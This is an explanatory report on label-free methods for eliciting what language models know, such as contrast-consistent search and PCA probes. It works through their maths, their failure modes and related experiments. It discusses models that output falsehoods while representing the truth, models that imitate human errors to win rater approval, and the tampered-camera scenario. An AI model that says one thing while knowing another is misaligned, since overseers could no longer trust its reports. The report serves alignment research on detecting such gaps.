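# Superhuman knowledge that no human holds and facts that humans get wrong: two cases for label-free elicitation

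## Reading a model's knowledge without labels, and how it can exceed ours

Label-free elicitation, which most researchers call unsupervised elicitation, is a family of techniques for finding out what an AI model takes to be true without giving it any answers that people have marked right or wrong. The models are mainly large language models, which pick up a great deal of information about the world by learning to predict a vast body of human writing. This report follows *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) in using "knowledge" for whatever in a model's weights produces consistently successful predictions. A model can know something in this sense and never output it.

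Researchers want label-free elicitation mostly for models that outperform the people who check them. These models raise two different problems. A model may represent the answer to a question on which people have no view. Or people may be confidently wrong, and the model, having learned from their writing, may represent both their mistake and the truth. A method that handles one problem may not handle the other.

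### Why human labels stop working

The usual way to get true answers from a model is to have people label answers to a set of questions, then train the model on those labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) describes how training can lead models to give false answers. A model that learns to imitate human text also learns to repeat common misconceptions. If developers instead reward answers that look true to human raters, the model can earn reward for false answers that the raters fail to catch. Making models bigger probably won't fix this on its own, because the problem comes from the training objective and has little to do with the model's capability.

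*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that training on mistaken human answers can make a model worse, and that training on human ratings can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. Bad labels can also be hard to spot. In one task from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), guessing an author's gender, the human labels were perfectly consistent, but only 60% of them were right on the test questions.

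*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes two things that a model might learn when people train it to answer questions. A direct translator reports what the model has worked out, in human terms. A human simulator answers with what it predicts a person would believe after seeing the same evidence. If every human label is correct, the two give identical answers on the training questions, so training cannot separate them. Once a label is wrong, the human simulator fits the data better because it reproduces the error.

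One partial solution is to train the model on easy questions, which people can answer reliably, and hope that it also learns to answer hard ones correctly. Label-free elicitation uses no labels and instead looks inside the model for something with the logical structure of truth. Collin Burns, the 2022 paper's first author, found this especially attractive because a method that never uses human judgment has no obvious reason to fail where human judgment does. Its success on questions that people can check is therefore at least some evidence that it works on questions they can't.

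### Contrast-consistent search, step by step

The best-known label-free method is contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced. It needs a set of yes-no questions, without their answers, and access to the model's activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text.

The first step is to build contrast pairs. A contrast pair is a question written twice with opposite answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one of the two is true, and the person building the pair does not need to know which.

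Next, the researcher runs both texts through the model and records the activations at the last token (the final word or piece of a word) in one layer. Burns and colleagues mostly used the last layer, though middle layers worked better for two of their models.

The two recordings differ in at least two ways. One text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", which is a large difference, and one text is true and the other false, which is the difference the researcher wants to find. To remove the first difference, the researcher averages the activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtracts that average from each of them, then does the same for the "No" texts. What remains should mostly reflect whether each text is true. Suppose that along some direction in activation space the "Yes" texts average 6 and the "No" texts average −6, and that the cat question's two texts measure 7.4 and −6.85. After the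 subtraction, they measure 1.4 and −0.85.

This step assumes that "Yes" is the right answer to some questions and "No" to others. If "Yes" were correct for every question, every "Yes" text would be true, and subtracting the average would remove the truth signal too. Canavan and colleagues tested something close to this with solutions to school maths problems. When every training solution was correct, probes from CCS did significantly worse than with a balanced set, as expected. When every training solution was incorrect, the probes did about as well as with a balanced set or better, which surprised the researchers and has no settled explanation.

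The last step is to look for a direction. CCS trains a probe, a very small classifier that sits on top of the activations and leaves the model itself alone. The probe takes a weighted sum of the centred activations $\tilde\phi(x)$ and squashes it into a number between 0 and 1:

$$p(x) = \sigma\big(\theta^\top \tilde\phi(x) + b\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The weights $\theta$ pick out the direction, and $p(x)$ is supposed to be the probability that the text $x$ is true. With no labels to aim at, the probe minimises a loss that depends only on how its two outputs for each pair fit together. Writing $p^+$ for the "Yes" text and $p^-$ for the "No" text, the loss for one question is

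$$L = \underbrace{\big[p^+ - (1-p^-)\big]^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min\{p^+,\,p^-\}^2}_{\text{confidence}}$$

and training minimises its average over all the questions. The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. On its own it would be perfectly happy with 0.5 and 0.5 for everything, hence the confidence term, which is small only when at least one of the two probabilities is close to zero.

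If the weighted sums for the cat question are again 1.4 and −0.85, with $b = 0$, the probe's outputs are $p^+ = 0.80$ and $p^- = 0.30$. The consistency term is $(0.80 - 0.70)^2 = 0.01$, the confidence term is $0.30^2 = 0.09$, and the loss is 0.10. A probe that gave 0.5 to both texts would have a loss of 0.25, and one that gave 0 to both would have a loss of 1, all of it from the consistency term. Outputs of 0.95 and 0.05 reduce the loss to 0.0025, so training ends up with outputs like these. CCS gets its answer by averaging the two estimates of "Yes", which for the original outputs gives $\frac{1}{2}(0.80 + 0.70) = 0.75$.

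(The confidence term has a small flaw. Outputs of 0.70 and 0.20 are just as inconsistent as 0.80 and 0.30 and just as far apart, but their loss is 0.05, half as much, so the formula pushes probabilities downwards for no good reason. Farquhar and colleagues repaired this by taking the minimum over $p^+$, $p^-$, $1-p^+$ and $1-p^-$, which gives both pairs a loss of 0.05.)

A simpler method applies principal component analysis (PCA) to the same contrast pairs. It subtracts each question's centred "No" activations from its centred "Yes" activations, then finds the direction along which these differences vary most, the top principal component. The sign of a question's difference along this direction determines its answer. The method does not use consistency or confidence.

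Across ten datasets and five models, Burns and colleagues report an average accuracy of 71.2% for CCS and 70.1% for the PCA variant. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on labels reached 83.7%. They also put a string of absurdly wrong answers in front of each question, including one that placed the 1992 Olympics on the moon. With one model, UnifiedQA, this cut the accuracy of direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that the probe reads something other than what the model is about to output, but the researchers note that correct answers in the same place had much the same effect, so it's hard to say what the prefix was doing. The questions in every dataset are also ones that people can answer well, such as whether a film review is positive, so the results show that these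 methods can work but don't test cases where the model knows more than its labellers.

It is a bit odd that PCA comes so close to CCS when it ignores the logical structure that motivated CCS. To see why, Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, examined the two terms of the CCS loss separately. On film reviews, a probe trained on both terms reached 87%, one trained on only the confidence term reached 81%, and one trained on only the consistency term reached 60%. So the confidence term does much more than rule out probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5: it rewards large projections, which occur along the high-variance directions that PCA finds. Schouten and Bloem add that the confidence term favors these directions even when the feature of interest is faint.

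### The missing sign

Suppose the probe had given 0.30 to "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.80 to "Are cats mammals? No". The loss would still be 0.10, but the averaged answer would be 0.25 instead of 0.75. Because the loss is the same for a probe for "true" and a probe for "false", CCS sorts statements into two groups without identifying which group is true. A principal component has the same ambiguity, since either end of its axis could stand for "true".

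In practice researchers use labels to settle this. Burns and colleagues scored both readings on the test set and kept the better one, so CCS could never score below 50%. Canavan and colleagues keep the sign with the better AUROC, the chance that a random true statement gets a higher score than a random false one. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting when models make things up, trains the CCS probe without labels, then uses the training labels only to decide whether to flip the score. This choice takes just one bit of information from the labels, but it still makes "label-free" a slight exaggeration.

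Burns and colleagues also sketched a way to identify which group contains the false statements without using any labels. If "Cats are mammals" and "Cats are reptiles" land in opposite groups, one is true and the other is false. Joining them with "and" therefore gives a false statement, so whichever group it lands in is the false one. This requires a model that handles "and" properly.

Fixing the sign on easy questions seems reasonable, because a single direction is supposed to work for every question. But it doesn't rule out a direction that tracks what people believe instead of what is true. Such a direction would also get the question about cats right and put "cats are mammals and cats are reptiles" on the false side, so it would pass the sign check unnoticed.

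### Truth-like features and salience

A truth-like feature is any internal feature that, like truth, behaves consistently under negation. A political party's beliefs are an example, because a party that accepts a claim rejects its negation, so a probe for those beliefs can have a very low CCS loss. The human-belief feature is the truth-like feature that tracks what people would say is true. Language models very likely have something of this kind, since they are trained to predict what people write. Farquhar and colleagues expect many truth-like features, for political groups, cultures, superstitions and individual famous people, because each helps to predict some part of the internet. They also prove that consistency alone cannot distinguish truth from other truth-like features.

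A label-free method usually finds the most salient feature, meaning the one that shows most strongly in the activations or predictions the method works on. A model may well have a truth direction, which is a direction in the activations along which true and false statements separate, but the method can still miss it if another feature is more salient.

Canavan and colleagues tested elicitation methods on the model Llama 3.1 8B, using school maths problems with one correct and one incorrect solution each. They picked one of the two solutions at random and marked it with an irrelevant feature. When the mark was a character in the prompt who agreed with that solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the mark was extra punctuation, and within 2 points when it was a change of grammatical tense. The researchers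 hypothesise that a character's agreement is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. That seems right, but the ranking by salience is inferred from the same accuracy drops it is meant to explain. They list human beliefs among the features that might be more salient than truth in real use.

Label-free elicitation can also fail when a concept is not salient enough to the model. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* introduces internal coherence maximization, which searches for the set of labels that is most coherent according to the model's own predictions. The paper includes a task designed to make the method fail, in which the hidden rule was that poems containing the word "sun" are better. The method did no better than guessing, because the model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun.

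### Burns's two worries

Burns described in 2022 what might go wrong when someone applies CCS to a much stronger model, a hypothetical successor he called GPT-n. If GPT-n learned to predict news articles from their publication dates so well that it could predict future articles, it would have to contain a picture of the world that is in some respects better than any person's. The question is whether CCS could read that picture. Burns was not much bothered by the method's unreliability at the time, which he expected further work to reduce, but he was more worried about two other problems.

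One concern was that GPT-n might hold superhuman beliefs and never connect them to language. A model can use a fact to make predictions without ever computing whether an English sentence about that fact is true. Burns compared this to MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, which has concepts beyond any human player's but no words for them. The CCS paper similarly notes that the method works only if the model can evaluate a statement and actually does so, and that nobody knows precisely when both conditions hold. If either fails, the activations contain no truth direction for these statements, so a better search will not find one.

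Burns also worried that the method would find "what a human would say". The search could return this human-belief feature even if the model also had a readable truth direction. He guessed that the language models of 2022 might contain little more than the human-belief feature. If so, CCS could have been reading human belief, and its accuracy would be the same on questions that people answer correctly.

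These worries call for different remedies, and the second is much more serious for some questions than for others. When people have no view, the human-belief feature should stay near 50/50, and Burns hoped to use that uncertainty to tell it apart from the model's own answer. But if people are confidently wrong, the feature gives a firm and consistent reading, with no sign that it isn't the model's own answer.

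### Four kinds of question

We can divide the questions by what people believe and where the true answer could have come from. A corrected mistake is a common misconception whose true answer experts know and have written down. Researchers can easily test these mistakes because they have the right answers needed to score a method. For example, Farquhar and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions from models. But the training text very likely contains the corrections too, so a probe that gets such a question right may have found only a feature that represents what experts write.

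A shared mistake is a question on which people confidently agree on a false answer and no one knows the true one. No one can give a current example, because identifying one would require knowing that the accepted answer is false. Christiano and colleagues describe a hypothetical one in which an AI system guards a diamond and someone tampers with the camera so that it still shows the diamond after the diamond is gone. Everyone watching the screen is sure that the diamond is safe. A model that correctly predicts the doctored footage has to represent the tampering somewhere.

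An unanswered question is one that people can ask in ordinary terms and the model can answer, but on which people have no settled view. Under concept mismatch, people can't even put the question in their own terms, because the model organises its knowledge in concepts that do not line up with human ones. In *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center described learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty of the whole problem.

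| Kind of question | Example | Reading of the human-belief feature | True answer in the training text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected mistake | "Does cracking your knuckles cause arthritis?" | "Yes" if it tracks popular opinion, "No" if it tracks doctors | Yes, next to the mistake |
| Shared mistake | "Is the diamond still in the vault?", when everyone has seen only the doctored footage | A confident "Yes", which is wrong | No |
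| Unanswered question | "Will this new drug beat a placebo in its first large trial?" | Close to 50/50 | No, though evidence that bears on it may be |
| Concept mismatch | Whether a Go position scores high on some internal measure for which players have no word | None, since people cannot pose the question | No, and ordinary language may have no way to state it |

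## When a human mistake competes with the truth

A label-free method can only pick up a human mistake if the model has learned it. Language models trained on contradictory text tend to favour the correct answers, so training seems to remove some kinds of human mistake before any label-free method is applied. It doesn't seem to remove all of them, and mistakes that many people share appear to remain.

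### Random errors and consistent errors

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, only on maths problems. Each of 5,000 problems appeared in the training text twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the text, each wrong solution contained its own random error. In the other, all the wrong solutions for a given type of problem followed the same false rule. Correct and wrong solutions were equally common and had the same format, so these features gave a model no basis for favouring either.

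The obvious test is to check whether the trained model gives the correct solution a higher probability than the wrong one, but this turns out to be misleading. Suppose the error in a problem could take ten forms. A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training text gives 50% to the correct solution and about 5% to each of the ten wrong ones. The correct solution then wins every head-to-head comparison, although the model doesn't favour correct solutions at all. Krestnikov therefore adds up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that the error generator could have produced:

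$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{wrong}_i)}$$

A model that copies frequencies scores exactly 50% on this measure, however many forms the error can take.

| Model size (parameters) | Correct share, random errors | Correct share, consistent false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
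| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

When the errors were random, only the largest of these models favoured the correct solutions, and only slightly. Compared with just the one wrong solution that appeared in the text, the correct solution got 77.6% of the probability, which makes the effect look three times as large. The very low scores of the smaller models are partly due to a flaw in the measure, because small models assign some probability to wrong solutions they had not been trained on. On a second set of problems, the 86-million-parameter model scored 59.4%, and the preference was already present at 12 million parameters.

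Models of every size showed no preference for the correct solutions over those that followed the consistent false rules. The scores fall slightly below 50% because the false solutions were a little shorter, and models give shorter text more probability. With solutions of equal length, the scores range from 46.7% to 49.3%. Krestnikov repeated the comparison on a larger set of problems, using models of up to 3.08 billion parameters. These models scored 54.5% to 56.8% against random errors and 49.3% to 50.7% against a consistent false rule.

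The one exception was a false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in each solution and left the remaining steps correct. It lost out to the correct solutions, which had a share of 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. Krestnikov has no measured explanation for this, so it isn't clear which consistent errors survive training.

The paper's title comes from a theory about why random errors lose. A model can store a single false rule compactly but has to memorise random errors one by one, so a model under pressure to compress its training text should drop the random errors. The first version of the paper claimed evidence for this. In its main experiment, going from one false rule to two, with the rule for each problem picked at random, raised the head-to-head score from 47% to 79%. But when Krestnikov measured the same models by share, the figure went from 47.9%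 to 47.8%. The jump had come from wrong solutions splitting their probability between two forms. Another experiment varied the number of constants a false rule had to store, from 1 to 64, and the share didn't rise there either. Krestnikov withdrew the claim and now treats compression only as the motivation for the work.

Making the errors more predictable did lower the share of the correct solutions. In a further experiment, Krestnikov kept the set of possible wrong answers fixed and changed only the rule for choosing among them in the training text. When the choice was random, the correct solutions had a share of 54.9% in a model with 474 million parameters. When a digit visible in the problem determined the choice, so that the model could learn which wrong answer to expect, their share fell to 43.4%. But the correct answer still had 65.1% when compared only with the particular wrong answer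 used in the text, so the lower share doesn't quite show that the model preferred the false answers. It may only reflect less confidence in the correct one.

### How far the analogy with shared mistakes holds

A shared mistake resembles a consistent false rule in the respect that seems to matter most. People who share a mistake give the same wrong answer to the same question in one document after another, so a model can predict that answer from the question. Typos, slips and wild guesses are more like the random errors. Krestnikov also tried consistent errors in ordinary prose, replacing every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo" in half of a set of Wikipedia paragraphs, and the models didn't favour the true versions there either. (This test lacked the control for length.)

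In one way the experiment makes it too easy for models to prefer the truth. Half of the solutions in the training text were correct, whereas with a shared mistake no document states the true answer. This proportion matters a great deal when errors are consistent. When solutions that followed the false rule made up 60% of the text, the models preferred them in 72% of comparisons, and at 80% of the text they preferred them in 90%. It would be surprising if a model gave a true answer that nobody had ever written down.

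In another way, the experiment makes the truth too hard to learn. Nothing else in the training text depended on whether a given solution was right, so the false rule never conflicted with anything. A real mistake does conflict with other evidence. A model has to represent the tampering to predict the doctored footage of the diamond, and it could similarly learn the truth behind other shared mistakes from facts that people recorded correctly but misinterpreted. Krestnikov mentions a variant with chained verification steps in which the correct solutions did better against a consistent rule. This might be the same effect on a small scale, but the result is based only on the head-to-head score.

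The experiment also measures only output probabilities, whereas label-free elicitation reads a model's activations. A model that splits its probability evenly between two systems of answers may well represent both. So the results make it plausible that the model represents a consistent human mistake, but they provide little evidence about whether it also represents the truth.

### Whether a model keeps the two apart

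If a model stored what people believe and what is true as a single feature, no method could separate them. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) gives some evidence that a model can have what the paper calls context-independent knowledge, a representation of the right answer that persists when the model outputs something different. Its "quirky" models had learned to give truthful answers in some contexts and untruthful ones in others. The researchers trained probes on the truthful contexts, then applied them to the untruthful ones. In the middle layers, the probes still found the right answers, whether they had been trained with or without labels. Probes trained on easy questions also worked on hard ones.

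This is encouraging, because it shows that a model can say something false while still representing what's true. But these models gave truthful answers in some contexts, and the researchers had the correct answers they needed to score the probes. When everyone shares a mistake, nobody gives the true answer anywhere in the training data. A model could represent a person's false answer separately from its own in the quirky setting and still merge the two when all of its training text repeats the mistake.

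### Why consistency cannot choose

Suppose a model represents both the truth and the human mistake. CCS is supposed to recognise truth by its consistency under negation, but Farquhar and colleagues prove that the CCS loss function favours neither the truth nor the mistake.

Their first theorem is that for any function $h$ that assigns 0 or 1 to each question $q$, there is a probe that has the lowest possible CCS loss and whose answers match $h$ exactly. The function could sort questions by their true answers, by the answers people believe, or by whether they contain the letter "k".

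The proof just constructs the probe. Let it give $p^+ = h(q)$ to the "Yes" text and $p^- = 1 - h(q)$ to the "No" text. Then

$$\text{consistency:}\quad \big[h(q) - (1 - (1 - h(q)))\big]^2 = \big[h(q) - h(q)\big]^2 = 0$$

$$\text{confidence:}\quad \min\{h(q),\, 1 - h(q)\}^2 = 0, \quad \text{since } h(q) \text{ is 0 or 1}$$

$$\text{answer:}\quad \tfrac{1}{2}\big[h(q) + (1 - (1 - h(q)))\big] = h(q)$$

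The loss is zero, which is the minimum. The proof holds for any $h$. If $h$ is what people believe, then when people share a mistake, the probe assigns 1 to the false answer and 0 to the true one, which is just as consistent as the reverse.

A real probe can only output values strictly between 0 and 1, so its loss never reaches zero. The second theorem covers this case. Given any probe and any set of yes-or-no answers, we can replace both of the probe's outputs $p$ with $1 - p$ wherever it disagrees with those answers. The new probe gives the chosen answers and has the same loss as before. This uses the corrected form of the loss, in which the confidence term treats 0 and 1 alike. In the cat example, outputs of 0.80 and 0.30 become 0.20 and 0.70, which changes the answer from 0.75 to 0.25 and leaves the loss at 0.05.

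This is much worse than the missing sign, which a single bit could settle. According to the second theorem, flipping any selection of answers leaves the fit unchanged. With 1,000 questions, $2^{1000}$ answer keys fit equally well, including one that matches the truth except on shared mistakes.

The theorems show that these probes exist as mathematical functions, which doesn't prove that CCS will fail. CCS uses a linear probe, which can only produce answers that some direction in the activations separates, and most of the $2^{1000}$ answer keys probably correspond to no such direction. That doesn't reassure me much here, because representing what people believe helps a model predict human text. Which probe CCS finds then depends on the prompt, the optimiser and the model, and Farquhar and colleagues see no robust argument that any of these favours the truth. By their account, Levinstein and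 Herrmann (2025) found in *Still no lie detector for language models* that CCS sometimes learns features uncorrelated with truth, and argued that consistency alone can't guarantee finding the truth.

Checking more logical relations than negation might help with human mistakes that clash with something else people believe. People often believe one thing, believe that it implies another, and reject the other. If a highly capable model is more coherent than the people it learned from, its own answers should pass more of these checks than the human-belief feature does. But the people watching the diamond on the doctored footage have coherent beliefs. They believe that the camera works, that it shows the diamond, and that the diamond is therefore there. Farquhar and colleagues also expect powerful models to simulate the beliefs of other agents, and features for those beliefs would pass additional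 consistency checks too.

### The experiments with Alice

Farquhar and colleagues also tested which feature the methods find in practice. They ran their experiments in 2023 on three models that are now several generations old. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, and the other two are versions of T5 with 11 billion, one of which, T5-FLAN-XXL, had extra training to follow instructions. Besides CCS and PCA, they used k-means, which sorts the differences between "Yes" and "No" activations into two clusters.

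In the explicit-opinion experiment, the task was to judge whether a film review was positive. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whom everyone agrees with and copies, then stated her opinion of the review. The researchers chose that opinion at random, so Alice was wrong about half the time. With Chinchilla, all three methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but predicted the review's actual sentiment poorly. A plot of the activations showed a large split by Alice's opinion and, within each half, a smaller split by the review's sentiment. So the model represented both, and the methods found the more prominent one. T5-FLAN-XXL was more robust, and gave a similar result only after the researchers repeated Alice's opinion several times.

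Farquhar and colleagues point out that they don't know whether the probes read Alice's beliefs. Each text has "positive" or "negative" in two places, as Alice's opinion and as the proposed answer, so a probe that only detects whether the two words match would produce the same results. In another experiment, they added either "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt at random, and with Chinchilla the accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. PCA and k-means sorted the texts by the added word, as did many of the CCS probes, which shows that the methods can fail even when the competing feature isn't anyone's belief.

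The implicit-opinion experiment is a better model of a shared mistake, because in it Alice is right about most things. The task was to choose which of two topics a short text was about. In the prompt's worked examples, Alice answered correctly unless the text was about a company, when she deliberately answered wrongly because she dislikes capitalism. The prompt didn't give her opinion on the text to be classified. Half of the texts were about companies.

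With Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer on companies while doing well on everything else. The probes differed only in their random starting values, so chance determined which answer CCS gave. PCA and k-means mostly got the companies right, although the activations formed four clusters that a method could have divided either way. The researchers had set each probe's sign using only the other topics, on which Alice is right, just as someone would who relied on questions that people can answer. This didn't catch the probes that gave Alice's wrong answers on companies.

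I'd also be careful not to read too much into this result. Each text ends by stating which choice Alice picks, so a probe that gives her wrong answer on companies could be correctly judging whether the text describes Alice accurately, rather than confusing her view with the truth. The result also didn't hold for the other models. T5-FLAN-XXL was accurate with or without Alice's bias, and the older T5 mostly seemed to distinguish companies from everything else.

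### TruthfulQA and the choice of prompt

TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) uses real misconceptions instead of invented opinions. The benchmark gives both true and false answers to each question, so these are mistakes that people have already corrected. Krestnikov describes the experiments with consistent false rules as a controlled version of TruthfulQA's finding that models repeat common falsehoods.

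Farquhar and colleagues turned these questions into contrast pairs by attaching a true or false answer at random, asking whether it was true, and ending one text with "True" and the other with "False". They compared three prompts. The first contained only the question and answer. The second began with instructions to interpret the question literally and not to fall for common myths. The third attributed the same instructions to a Professor Smith, using wording from the TruthfulQA paper. With Chinchilla, accuracy was poor on the first prompt and better on the other two, especially for PCA and k-means. The pattern was less systematic for T5-FLAN-XXL, and the older T5 mostly performed at chance on all three.

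The researchers argue that a method that really detected knowledge would give the same results whether or not the prompt mentions myths. A warning about myths may change what the model computes and make the true answer more salient, but this doesn't help much in practice, because we need TruthfulQA's answer key to tell which prompt is better. And when experts share a common mistake, the warning may well push the model towards the wrong answer a careful expert would give.

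### A worked example with two features

The small example below uses invented numbers to illustrate how much stronger human belief has to be before it wins out over the truth. The numbers aren't measurements of any model.

Take 1,000 questions. People get 700 right and 100 wrong, and have no view on the other 200. Let $t$ be $+1$ if the true answer is "Yes" and $-1$ if it is "No". Let $h$ be the same for the answer people believe, with $h = 0$ where they have no view. In each group, "Yes" is correct for half of the questions, so both averages are zero. The model represents truth and human belief along two directions at right angles to each other. The truth feature has strength 1, and the human-belief feature has strength $s$. The difference between a question's "Yes" and "No" activations is then

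$$d = (t,\; s\,h)$$

PCA looks for the direction along which these differences vary most. To find it, we need the averages of $t^2$, $h^2$ and $th$ over all 1,000 questions. The first is 1, the second is 0.8, because people have a view on 800 questions, and the third is $0.7 - 0.1 = 0.6$. These give the matrix

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6\,s \\ 0.6\,s & 0.8\,s^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the top principal component is the eigenvector of $C$ with the largest eigenvalue. For $s = 1.2$ that eigenvalue is 1.8 and the component is $w = (0.669,\ 0.743)$. The table shows where each group of questions lands along it when the true answer is "Yes". A positive number means that PCA gets the question right. When the true answer is "No", every sign flips.

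| Questions | Difference $d$ | Position along $w$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 that people get right | (1, 1.2) | 0.669 + 0.892 = 1.561 | Right |
| 100 that people get wrong | (1, −1.2) | 0.669 − 0.892 = −0.223 | Wrong |
| 200 on which people have no view | (1, 0) | 0.669 | Right |

The component blends the truth feature and the human-belief feature because the two agree on most questions. Where people have no view, the belief feature contributes nothing and the truth feature determines the answer. Where people are confidently wrong, the two features have opposite signs and the belief feature outweighs the truth feature. PCA answers 900 questions correctly, but someone who checked it against people's own answers would find agreement on all 800 questions that people have an answer to, and would have no reason to suspect the 100 errors.

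If both features have strength 1, the component becomes $(0.763,\ 0.646)$. The 100 mistaken questions then project to $+0.117$, and PCA classifies all 1,000 correctly. The component weights truth more heavily because truth varies on every question, while human belief is zero on 200 of them.

The switch happens when the 100 questions land exactly at zero, which requires $w_1 = s\,w_2$, so $w$ must be proportional to $(s, 1)$. Multiplying by the matrix gives

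$$C\begin{pmatrix} s \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.6\,s \\ 1.4\,s^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

This is a multiple of $(s, 1)$ only if $1.4\,s^2 = 1.6$, so $s = \sqrt{8/7} \approx 1.07$. A human-belief feature about 7% stronger than the truth feature is therefore enough to turn all 100 answers from right to wrong. Real activations are noisy and contain many more features, so the change would be more gradual. A different mix of questions would also move the threshold.

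CCS doesn't have this threshold, but it can still fail to favour the truth. Suppose the centred "Yes" and "No" activations are mirror images, $d/2$ and $-d/2$. Then any direction gives two probabilities that add up to one (with $b = 0$), and the consistency term vanishes. For the truth and PCA directions, making the weights larger pushes all the probabilities towards 0 or 1, so the confidence term can get arbitrarily close to zero. The two directions therefore tie, although they disagree on 100 questions. The pure human-belief direction has a higher loss, because it gives 0.5 to both answers on the 200 questions on which people have no view.

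### How many truth-like features there are

To avoid ending up with the wrong truth-like feature, Burns proposed finding all of them and then working out which one represents the model's own view. He suggested running the search repeatedly, each time looking for a feature uncorrelated with those already found. This is practical only if there aren't too many truth-like features.

Burns expected there to be few candidates for the model's own view. When a model reads an arbitrary question and answer, it may be useful to compute whether the answer is true and whether a person would think so. It's much less useful to compute whether Bill Gates would think so, unless the prompt mentions him. Burns usually imagined needing one to three more bits of information to pick out the model's own view from two to eight candidates. Even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, didn't seem very different to him.

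Farquhar and colleagues expect many more, pointing out that language models can represent a great many features. The two sides are partly counting different things. Burns counts features that a model computes regardless of the prompt, while Farquhar and colleagues also count features like Alice's opinion, which appear because a prompt introduces them. But it's hard to know in advance whose beliefs an ordinary question will bring up. A question about tax could easily activate features for several political parties without naming any of them.

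Another researcher objected that even a few thousand would be an optimistic estimate, and that the number could grow exponentially with the number of dimensions in the activations. Suppose a model stores each of $d$ unrelated facts along its own axis, at $+1$ for the true statement and $-1$ for its negation. Any direction made by picking $+1$ or $-1$ for every axis puts each statement and its negation on opposite sides, so it is truth-like. There are $2^d$ such directions, and only one gets every fact right. Three facts give eight directions, and 100 facts give about $10^{30}$.

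The objector didn't think real models store facts this way. A model might instead have features for groups of facts, such as those that one political party accepts and another rejects. If truth later became useful, the model could combine these features instead of building a separate one for truth, and many other combinations would then be truth-like too.

One reply to this objection was that a model can't have exponentially many features because it has to store them in its parameters. The number of parameters grows roughly with the square of the activations' dimension, or slightly faster if deeper networks are included, so the number of features can't grow much faster than that. The objector answered that by "feature" he meant only a direction with a low CCS loss. I think both are right. The parameter count limits how many different things a model can compute but not how many directions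 a search can return, and a person using CCS has to worry about the directions.

In 2023 work cited by Farquhar and colleagues, Fabien Roger constructed several different probes that all had low CCS loss and high accuracy. He ran CCS repeatedly, requiring each new direction to be at right angles to all the previous ones. After twenty rounds, the average accuracy had fallen only slightly. Burns found this interesting but asked how many of the twenty were really different, since directions that sort statements into the same two groups are equivalent for his purposes. Ordinary test questions can't fully settle this, because two directions can agree on everything that people get right and still disagree on the mistakes people share.

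Even a very short list of candidates may not include the truth feature. The worked example has two truth-like features, and PCA produces two components, which are uncorrelated, as Burns's search requires. For $s = 1.2$, the second component is $(0.743,\ -0.669)$. It classifies the 100 mistaken questions and the 200 unanswered ones correctly, but narrowly misclassifies the other 700. Neither component is the truth feature, although a suitable combination of the two would recover it exactly. Burns's test for the model's own view is that it should be confident where people have no opinion. This doesn't help to choose between the components, because both give clear answers on the 200 unanswered questions.

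## When no human has an answer

When people have no view on a question, there is no human mistake for a label-free method to pick up, but it's also less clear that the model has an answer for the method to find. A language model learns whatever helps it predict human text, and the truth of a statement that no writer can judge seems to make little difference to what people write.

### Why a model might represent the answer anyway

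Burns (2022), in *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, argues that GPT-n would represent the truth of such statements. Suppose a researcher had the true answers to a set of very hard questions that GPT-n can answer and people can't, and put the questions and answers into a prompt, followed by a new question of the same kind. Burns predicts that GPT-n would answer the new question correctly, because a good predictor should predict another correct answer after a run of correct ones.

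To do this, the model has to register that the answers in the prompt are correct. Burns concludes that it is useful for a model to represent whether a text is true, because this is evidence about the speaker that helps predict what the speaker writes next. He compares truth to sentiment, which language models represent for the same reason.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose the model gives a 1% chance that the writer of the prompt knows all the answers, and otherwise assumes that the writer is guessing and gets half of the yes-no questions right. Each correct answer doubles the odds that the writer knows, so after $k$ correct answers they are

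$$\frac{P(\text{knows})}{P(\text{guesses})} = \frac{0.01}{0.99}\times 2^{k}$$

After ten correct answers the odds are about 10 to 1, a probability of 91%. The model can make this update only if it works out which answers are right. But if no document in the training text came from such a writer, the model might start from one in a billion, and would then need 30 correct answers to reach even odds. When the model reads only one question, it gains almost nothing by working out the answer.

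Burns hypothesizes that GPT-n will either represent the truth of superhuman statements or be easy to modify so that it does, with a suitable prompt or a change in training. For example, he suggests a prompt that makes the model treat a truthful superhuman speaker as a real possibility. He also thinks it's much easier to get a model to compute whether a statement is true than to get it to output the answer. Label-free elicitation only needs the model to compute it.

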